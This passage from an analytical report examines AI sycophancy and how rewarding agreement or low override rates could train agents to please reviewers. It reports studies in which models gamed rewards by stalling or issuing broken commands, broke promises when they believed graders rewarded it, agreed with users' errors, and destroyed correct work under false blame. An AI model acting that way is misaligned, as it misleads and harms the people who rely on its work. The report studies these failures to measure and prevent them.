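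A version of the model after reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the version before it. If most prompts favor correction, one possible explanation is that a model that already agrees with a mistake only 2% of the time can improve by at most two percentage points but can get much worse.

### Penalising agreement

The theory also leads to a remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

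λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) among agreeing responses, and *m*₀ is the average among corrections. In the first example, λ is ln(2.72 ÷ 1) = 1. Subtracting 1 from the agreeing responses makes their score equal to that of the corrections, and the agreement rate stays at 20%.

The paper proves that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty keeps the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve most of the other things the model learned. It doesn't remove the initial 20%. Developers can also use a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which is more practical than calculating one for each. The paper reports no training with the penalty, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N*.

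It is hard to know when to apply the penalty. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as selective framing, and a model under strong training may find ways to agree that the detector misses. The developer also has to know which users are wrong. In the invoice office, that means paying someone to work out the right answer for a sample of exceptions, an expense the approval log was supposed to avoid. Penalising all agreement would be cheaper, but it would also penalise the agent on the many files where the clerk is right.

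### How much people's preferences reward agreement

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues question how far human ratings are to blame for sycophancy. They used three datasets in which people had chosen between responses. An AI grader scored each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). It also judged whether the claim was valid, so that agreeing with a correct user wouldn't count as sycophancy. On a test sample, the AI grader agreed with most human graders 92% of the time about whether a response's agreement was inappropriate.

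In three preference datasets, people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, they preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie on agreeableness.

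Many of the larger gaps were in cases where the user was right, as the table shows.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

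The datasets differ most on agreement with invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters rewarded it more than agreement with valid facts, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalised it. High stakes didn't reliably make people prefer being challenged. The gap rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They suggest collecting ratings from more representative groups and rebalancing the data so that training doesn't reward agreement when users need correction.

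### How both findings can hold

The Meta study and the theory are compatible. The theory concerns only prompts where the user is wrong, and even there the reward models favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts. If agreement is preferred on some kinds of prompt and correction on others, we would expect small average gaps in preference data. But under the theory, training responds to the preference on each prompt, so a model can become more sycophantic about moral disputes even if the average hardly favours agreement.

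Small gaps can also matter more than they appear to. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% rate falls between the 55% and 73% rows of the earlier table, where strong training at least doubled agreement. The comparison is loose because the dataset figures include agreement with valid claims, and the winning response may have been better in other ways.

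A reward model may also apply what it learns from valid claims to invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. In the earlier invoice office example, which is an extreme case, the clerk has a view on all 1,240 exceptions and is right about 1,200. A reward model trained on the log could predict approvals very well just by checking whether a proposal matches the clerk's view. That shortcut fails on the 40 exceptions the clerk gets wrong, and the log doesn't show which ones they are.

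The clerk may also reward agreement more consistently than these raters do. Even the lay people in the diagnosis experiment, who often deferred to the AI, accepted nearly all of its answers that agreed with theirs but fewer than half of those that disagreed.

### AI judges can reward agreement too

Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI judges, which could avoid raters' biases. A second experiment in the Meta study shows how an AI judge can introduce its own bias.

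Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with thousands of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations and picked 20, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions, or rubrics, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

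Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Emphasising the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The overall difference grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, as one would expect if training amplifies a small bias.

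The effect is modest, and about a third of it comes from the opposite rubrics reducing agreement. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising supportive values added only 2 percentage points. The researchers also chose the values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

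A company that replaces the clerk's approvals with an AI judge should therefore read the judge's instructions closely. Telling the judge to reward proposals that are "helpful to the finance team" could again train the agent to please people rather than be right.

### When the person who is wrong does the rating

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a response that seems supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the response that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They call this the author-coupling conjecture, and predict that models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than models trained on independent ratings.

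Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. The gap on these claims was much smaller in HH-RLHF, whose raters chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF.

Experiments show that users like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people either imagined themselves in an interpersonal conflict or discussed a real one of their own with an AI. They rated responses that took their side 9–15% higher in quality than responses that didn't. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

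The preference was, if anything, weaker among people discussing their own conflicts (0.46 points on a seven-point scale) than among those imagining one (0.64 and 0.90). This is weak evidence against the conjecture, but these experiments don't test it properly. People discussed their own conflicts in a live chat, whereas those imagining one saw a single written reply, and nobody rated responses to somebody else's problem.

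The clerk wrote the note on the file and then judged the proposal that contradicts it, so the clerk's judgment is as closely coupled to the note as a rater's can be. If the conjecture is right, approvals from a second clerk who hadn't seen the note would be safer to train on.

### Whether the right answer survives inside the model

A sycophantic agent might have lost the ability to work out the right answer, or might still have it but not use it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined the internal workings of three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to see how a user's opinion changes the answer. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer.

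A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then repeated the run with the opinion, each time replacing one layer's activity with the same layer's activity from the run without it. If this restored the right answer, the activity they replaced had been carrying the opinion's influence.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the model around layer 12, but its answer took shape only from layer 17 onwards. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the user's suggestion. When Chen and colleagues switched these heads off, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads responded when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they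 weren't just copying a word.

The model therefore keeps the ability to answer correctly, but the user's opinion steers it toward the wrong answer before retrieval. The heads that retrieve the answer then encode the user's choice, so the model isn't finding the right answer and then hiding it. Earlier work described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) instead traced sycophancy to late layers overriding what a model had learned.

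The argument that a model gives a wrong answer despite encoding the right one is stronger when the user only asks "Are you sure?". Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of attention heads responds to this question. Several of these heads encode the original correct answer and appear to suppress it. But the model has just given that answer in the conversation, which makes it less surprising that the heads encode it.

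If larger models work the same way, hiding the clerk's note should restore much of an agent's accuracy on the files where the note is wrong. Removing the heads that carry opinions would be riskier. The accuracy check used questions with no opinion attached, so it doesn't show whether the model could still use a correct tip from the clerk. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who pruned a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models, warn that such interventions can make a model less responsive to context in general.

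### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy was common in 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, but the models it tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have overtaken.

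Newer models do much better on some older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates near zero for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tests modelled after those of Sharma and colleagues. But on a test of social sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing in half of the cases where the user was in the wrong. That test used only ten prompts, so the 50% figure is very rough. Still, a model can learn to correct plain factual errors without challenging users' accounts of disputes any more often.

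Sycophancy varies widely between models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed their stance at rates ranging from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, with more capable models reversing less often. In the Meta study, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, and all of them rose when a profile of the user preceded the question. The models also agreed inappropriately about 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. This pattern would be bad in an invoice agent, because the agent would object least often to stubborn clerks.

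It is less clear whether sycophancy is declining over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations supporting the user's view than opposing it, and found no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48.

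Results for a single model can also look contradictory. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging or moralising. Yet in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's test, Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time. A vendor's low sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will treat a clerk's notes. The company would learn more by testing the agent with and without those notes.

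## Whether a promotion record changes how an agent behaves

A promotion alone doesn't change how the invoice agent behaves if it keeps the same model and instructions and has no memory of earlier cases. The record can change behaviour only if somebody feeds it back to the agent, or uses it to decide which agent to keep. There are at least five ways to do that:

- The vendor trains the model on the clerk's acceptances and corrections.
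- The agent retrieves past corrections from memory while it works.
- People rewrite the agent's instructions to reduce overrides.
- The company keeps the versions or vendors with the highest agreement rates.
- Somebody tells the agent what earns a promotion.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that promoted agents based on their override rates and then measured whether they became more sycophantic. The evidence covers these routes separately, and most of it comes from settings where no agent was being considered for promotion.

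### Training on acceptances and rejections

If the clerk's corrections become training data, as Weber and Taneja propose, the reward tilt determines whether the agent learns to agree with more errors. Two products from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, show that training on users' reactions can also teach a model to avoid being judged.

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on what users accept and reject. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

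0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

That result makes sense for autocomplete, where bad suggestions are a nuisance. But suppose a company wants a 95% agreement rate and sets the agent's reward the same way. The reward is then 0.05 for an accepted proposal and −0.95 for a rejected one. If the clerk accepts 70% of corrections to a "duplicate" note, proposing one has an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25. Training would teach the agent not to propose these corrections, even though the clerk would accept most of them.

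Composer, Cursor's coding agent, found other ways to avoid a bad score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a version retrained on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands from the training data.

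Cursor caught the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. The company argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is fair when users later see the code fail, but a clerk who is wrong about an invoice may never find out. Neither account measures sycophancy, so they show only that a model can learn to avoid rejection without getting better at the work.

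### Remembering past corrections

Memory can change an agent's behaviour on the next case, without any training. In the Meta study of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic user when it shouldn't. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to what the profile said about the user, not just to the extra text. The effect was about as large for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones.

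The effect was weaker when a long, unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with inappropriate agreement only 2.42 points above the level without a profile. An agent that fetches the clerk's most relevant corrections just before each decision puts them where they are likely to influence it most.

A log of corrections might influence an agent more than a personal profile does, because the log shows exactly what the clerk rejects. The log might also do some good, because many of the corrections are right.

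Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested factual questions where memories pointed to a wrong answer. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 18.67% of the time. With seven memory systems, the rate rose to 32–43%, and accuracy fell from 74% to 56–63%. Telling the model to use memory with caution helped in some cases where a memory conflicted with the evidence, but it made the model 13–21% worse at using preferences it was supposed to follow. An invoice agent would face the same trade-off, since a clerk's corrections mix facts about suppliers with personal preferences and mistakes.

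Some agents also write their own notes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a user make a claim in one chat and then ask neutral questions in a new one, across 1,600 tasks and 16 models. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept, so the note may not explain the whole gap. Changing the notes gives better evidence of their effect. For one model, editing the stored note cut the failure rate from about 36% to 30% in one agent framework and from 38% to 32% in another. This worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

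In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. A clerk's comment that something is "probably a duplicate" could thus become a standing rule that this supplier bills twice. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-6 Sol failed in about 15% of runs or fewer, compared with more than half for GPT-5.5.

A log of overrides also includes complaints about correct work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such complaints in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In 365 tasks, an agent that had produced or inherited correct work received a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. The agent could not check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In Claude Code, 14 models damaged the correct work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7.

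The accusation was especially effective when it was in the project's background files. In 39.7% of those runs, the agent accepted the blame and made the harmful change. An invoice agent would encounter old overrides in much the same way, as background to its next task.

### Rewriting the instructions

A manager reads the 15 modified proposals and notices that in six of them the agent disputed the clerk's notes about duplicates. The manager tells the agent to follow those notes, and overrides fall the next month. The agent has improved if the clerk was right about the six invoices, but otherwise the manager has unintentionally taught it to go along with the clerk's mistakes. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

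*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes automating this kind of cycle, so that evaluation results change the agent. It models this on staff appraisals, and cites personnel research in which raters' own tendencies explained more of the variation in ratings than the performance itself did. If the loop used one clerk's overrides, it would partly fit the agent to that clerk's tendencies.

No study here measures how editing instructions to reduce overrides affects sycophancy, but instructions can change how an agent responds to criticism. In the false-accusation tests, Mao and colleagues added a rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For the two models they tried it on, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Given an effect that large, a careless rule could plausibly make an agent much more compliant.

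### Keeping the versions that people approve

Choosing between agents can favour those that agree with people's mistakes, even if no single agent changes. Suppose a company starts with a pool of agent versions, of which 40% agree with the clerk when the clerk is wrong and 60% correct the clerk. In those cases, the clerk approves 90% of the agreeing proposals and 70% of the corrections. In each round, the company keeps versions in proportion to their approvals.

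Each round multiplies the ratio of agreeing versions to correcting versions by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The ratio starts at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and reaches 2.34 after five rounds. By then, about 70% of the versions are agreeing ones.

But that calculation counts only the cases where the clerk is wrong, and the company doesn't know which those are. Suppose the clerk is wrong in a tenth of all cases and approves both types of version about 97.8% of the time in the rest. The agreeing versions are then approved 97% of the time overall and the correcting versions 95%, so the ratio grows by only 2% a round.

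| Rounds of selection | Yes-men, if only the clerk's mistakes count | Yes-men, if all cases count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 42.5% |

At the slower pace, it would take about 60 rounds for yes-men to make up 70% of the pool. The difference is also hard to detect, because a standard statistical test needs about 1,500 decisions from each version to have an 80% chance of finding it. That is more than the 1,240 in IDC's example.

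This is only partly reassuring, because a company can act on a difference in agreement rates without testing it. If it kept whichever of two versions had the higher rate, it would pick the yes-man about 70% of the time after 100 decisions each, and about 99% after 1,240. If it instead required 95% agreement over 1,240 decisions, the yes-man would almost always pass, while the version that corrects the clerk would pass about half the time.

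A difference in ordinary competence can cancel the effect. If the clerk approves the correcting version 2.2 percentage points more often in the cases where the clerk is right, the two versions tie. A company choosing between a good agent and a mediocre one will therefore often pick the good one, regardless of how either handles the clerk's mistakes. The bias matters most when the agents are otherwise about equally good.

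Companies do choose between versions based on differences this small. Jackson and colleagues report that when Cursor tested an improved Composer 1.5 on its users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply. Cursor has enough users to measure such changes, but an invoice office does not. Cursor also runs new versions through its own tests before releasing them, so it doesn't rely on user reactions alone.

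Selection can also reduce sycophancy if the judge is good at spotting errors. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested models on false theorems that a user had asked them to prove. When a model wrote four answers, judged them against each other and picked one, sycophancy fell by 5.4% for a small model and 8.6% for a larger one.

### Telling the agent what earns promotion

IDC's hypothetical agent cites its own record when it requests more autonomy, so it presumably has information about the conditions for promotion. A person who knew those conditions would have a reason to avoid arguments, but the few experiments on models suggest that merely mentioning a reward has little effect or the opposite effect.

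*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports 240 runs in which some agents read that their "bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The message made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. Agents claimed a success they hadn't achieved at a rate between 0% and 1.7%. But the tasks were short and a separate check determined each result, so the agents had no mistaken reviewer to please.

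*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) uses a task closer to office work. Models in twelve settings played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much to set aside for unpaid bills. Somebody then told them the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The models moved their estimates in the suggested direction when this came from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm. In most settings, they didn't do so when it came from the client's chief financial officer.

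When the partner or the client added a hint about the associate's career, the models revised their estimates less and wrote that the hint threatened their independence. They probably learned from their training text that auditing rules warn about such inducements. A line in an agent's instructions promising a promotion for 98% agreement looks much less like a bribe. The models also deferred to colleagues when no reward was on offer, which is more worrying for the invoice office because the clerk is a colleague.

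Wording can still change the kind of mistake a model makes. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praising caution made the small model GPT-OSS-20B slightly more accurate when it reasoned at length, while praising competence led to shorter answers and more confident errors.

### What withheld disagreement looks like

An agent can give in to any of these pressures without saying anything false. It could propose paying an invoice and not mention that the two delivery notes have different dates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omitting a relevant concern as sycophancy, along with hedging that implies agreement.

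An agent can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In one of the false-accusation tasks, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate and had no replacement, then removed the certificate anyway and took the site off its secure connection. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in about 20% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence supporting the work. A company that checks only whether its agent can spot a problem would miss these failures.

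Softened warnings are harder to identify. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models three flawed instructions from management. One was to move half of a product's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100%. GPT-5.1 pointed out the flaw but redefined the goals so it could continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected outright, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the plan.

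More models accepted the least dramatic flaw than any other. Three of the four accepted a definition of "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month, whereas only DeepSeek accepted an instruction to invent the cause of an incident. This is weak evidence, because each kind of flaw had only one scenario, but it is relevant to an invoice office, where mistakes are usually undramatic.

People's ratings may encourage agents to soften their objections. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower, while cautious wording made almost no difference. If clerks react similarly, an agent would lose approvals by declining to recommend payment but not by writing "may be worth a second look", even though the clerk is more likely to miss a concern worded that way.

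Composer asked more questions, though an agent that avoids friction might be expected to ask fewer. Whether an agent asks more or fewer depends on what the company counts. If questions don't affect the override rate, asking them is a safe way to avoid a decision, but if the company counts them as failures to work alone, the agent does better by guessing. The clerk may not notice the guess. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had an AI judge score business recommendations before and after experts cleared up ambiguities in the task. Clearer tasks raised the score for following the constraints from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, but the recommendations seemed no more ready to act on than those based on guesses.

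Finally, an agent can stick to proposals that nobody will dispute, as Cursor Tab did by making fewer suggestions. Some of Wang's models showed a related habit of revising their estimates only when the challenger wanted a more conservative figure. An invoice agent with that habit would give in readily when the clerk wanted to hold a payment but resist when the clerk wanted to make one. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, and the reason for the delay might never appear in the override log.

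### Whether trained honesty would resist the pressure

Developers train models to be honest, so an agent might keep raising objections even when agreeing would earn it more autonomy. Some results support this. The user profile barely affected Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged all three flawed instructions in the management test.

A model may be honest because it has learned that honesty scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish this from honesty that doesn't depend on the score. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to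 choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its behavior depended far more on what it believed would score well.

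The experiment shows why a good record can't establish whether a model aims to be honest or to score well. Both aims produce the same behavior as long as honesty scores well. The experiment doesn't show trained honesty failing, because these versions of o3 had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. An agent that reads its own override log has detailed information about how its reviewer grades.

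Telling an agent about a reward in its instructions, as the bonus message did, had little effect, while beliefs instilled through training changed its behaviour a great deal. On this evidence, training the agent on the clerk's approvals is a bigger risk for a company than telling it about the threshold.

However, honesty training doesn't protect against selection. An agent that corrects the clerk every time ends up with a lower agreement rate, and if the company then replaces it with a more agreeable agent, the benefit of its honesty training is lost.

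## Measuring whether a disagreement was right

To reward agents only for justified disagreement, a company needs to know whether the reviewer's own view was right in each case and whether the agent agreed with it. An override log doesn't contain either fact.

Suppose the invoice office has 1,000 exceptions, each with two possible answers, pay or hold. The clerk notes a first view of every exception before reading the agent's proposal, and an auditor later works out the right answer. The clerk's first view is wrong in 100 cases. Agent B disagrees with the clerk in 80 of those cases and in 20 of the 900 where the clerk is right.

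| | Agent agrees | Agent dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's first view is wrong | 20 shared errors | 80 warranted dissents |
| Clerk's first view is right | 880 sound agreements | 20 unwarranted dissents |

The *precision* of an agent's dissent is the share of its dissents that were warranted. Its *recall* is the share of the clerk's errors that the agent challenged. Both are 80 out of 100 for B, but they can differ. An agent that objects only once, to an obvious forgery, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

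### A cut-off that promotes the wrong agent

Another agent, A, always proposes whatever the clerk already thinks. The clerk never overrides it, and all 100 of the clerk's errors go through.

B's record looks worse. The clerk accepts 40 of its warranted dissents but rejects the other 40 and the 20 unwarranted ones, for a total of 60 overrides. The remaining errors are the 20 that B never challenged and the 40 where the clerk rejected a warranted dissent.

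| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 6% |
| Errors after the clerk's review | 100 | 60 |
| Errors if the agent acted alone | 100 | 40 |
| Result under a 3% cut-off | Promoted | Refused |

Promotion lets an agent act alone, and acting alone B would make fewer than half as many errors as A.

B's override rate also depends heavily on the clerk. If the clerk had accepted all 80 warranted dissents, the rate would have been 2%, with 20 errors left. If the clerk had rejected every dissent, the rate would have been 10%, with 100 errors left. B's proposals are the same in all three cases, but B passes the 3% cut-off only if the clerk accepts at least 70 of the 80 warranted dissents.

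### Telling the agent's performance from the clerk's

Precision and recall describe the agent's dissent, but the same cases also give ratios for how the clerk responds to it. This clerk is discerning but stubborn, accepting 50% of warranted dissents and none of the unwarranted ones.

*When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) recommends that managers track override accuracy, the share of a team's reversals of AI recommendations that are correct, alongside the override rate. Here the clerk was right in 20 of 60 overrides, so override accuracy is 33%. A manager who saw that figure next to B's 6% override rate would have good reason to question the clerk before refusing the agent. Override accuracy can't be calculated for A.

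Researchers who study human reliance on AI draw similar distinctions. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) separates overuse of an AI when it is wrong from underuse when it would help. *Learning to Trust* (2026) measures how often people recognise a correct AI answer as correct, and how often they mistake a wrong one for correct. Such measures can vary widely even when agreement is high. Campagner et al. (2026) examined 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found up to 81% alignment with the AI, but appropriate reliance varied.

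Even precision depends partly on how often the clerk errs. Suppose B moves to an office where the clerk errs in only 20 of 1,000 cases, and B still challenges the same shares of the clerk's wrong and right views. It now makes 16 warranted dissents and about 22 unwarranted ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 42% although the agent hasn't changed. A company should therefore compare agents on the same clerk's cases.

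### Why counting dissents breeds contrarians

Rewarding agents for disagreeing, in order to discourage yes-men, would favor an agent C that always disagrees. C challenges all 100 of the clerk's errors, so it beats B on recall and on the number of warranted dissents. But its precision is only 10%, and it would make 900 errors if it acted alone.

Counting the errors left after review doesn't reliably expose C either. If the clerk accepted half of C's warranted objections and none of the others, as with B, only 50 errors would remain, ten fewer than with B. But the clerk would have to read 1,000 objections and reject all 900 unwarranted ones. If the clerk accepted 6% of those, 104 errors would remain, more than if the agent had said nothing.

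*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) uses balanced accuracy to measure how agents respond to criticism of their finished work. An agent makes a false reversal when mistaken criticism leads it to break something that was right, and a missed correction when it leaves a fault in place despite valid criticism. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct work the agent preserves and the share of faulty work it repairs. The equivalent for the invoice office averages the share of the clerk's errors that the agent challenges and the share of the clerk's correct views that it accepts. A, the yes-man, scores (0% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 50%, C, the contrarian, scores (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%, and B scores 89%.

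One of Bui's experiments shows that half of this measure can mislead on its own. Five Gemini models reviewed reports and calculations after a complaint, which was mistaken in 75 trials and valid in 25. Standard agents repaired 96% of the faulty drafts but spoiled 55% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 71%. When agents recorded their main claims and their confidence before reading the complaint, they repaired 92% and spoiled 12%, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. Anyone who counted only the repairs would have preferred the standard agents. When agents wrote the same record after reading the complaint, balanced accuracy rose only to about 75%.

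Bui also told models to stand firm and tested them with 238 valid and 238 mistaken hints on hard academic questions. With more insistent instructions, the models rejected more of the mistaken hints, but also more of the valid ones.

Changing a model's internal activity can have the same side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) adjusted a small Llama model's activations to make it agree less. Its agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had sided with whatever the user said, but also by 20% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false claims would have missed the drop in agreement with facts, because the model already rejected nearly all false claims.

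Raw counts of changed answers are just as ambiguous. According to *PARROT* (2025), an earlier test called SycEval measured an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but in most of those cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one under pressure.

Precision is especially hard to maintain when the clerk is usually right. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tests whether AI models raise an alarm when someone makes a mistake in a household task. On a set of 60 episodes, models that reasoned first raised a well-timed alarm in 42–50% of the episodes with errors, but also raised alarms in 30–77% of the correct ones. Most models that didn't reason rarely raised an alarm at all. In the invoice office, even the best of those figures, 50% and 30%, would mean 50 warranted objections and 270 unwarranted ones, a precision of 16%, which is so low that a clerk would soon stop reading the objections.

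### Checking disagreements against what happened

The most direct way to find out who was right is to wait for the outcome or pay somebody to establish it. If the office has recorded the clerk's first views, it can start with the 100 cases where B dissented. When there are only two possible answers, B was right and the clerk wrong in each of the 80 warranted dissents, and the reverse is true of the 20 unwarranted ones. B alone would therefore make exactly 80 − 20 = 60 fewer errors than the clerk alone. The auditor can learn this without checking the other 900 cases, because B and the clerk gave the same answer in each.

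Recall takes more work to measure, because the errors B missed are hidden among the 900 agreements. A random check of 300 agreements would find about seven shared errors, give or take two. Multiplying by three gives an estimate of about 20 shared errors in total, which puts B's recall at roughly 75–85%. An auditor would rework 400 invoices instead of 1,000.

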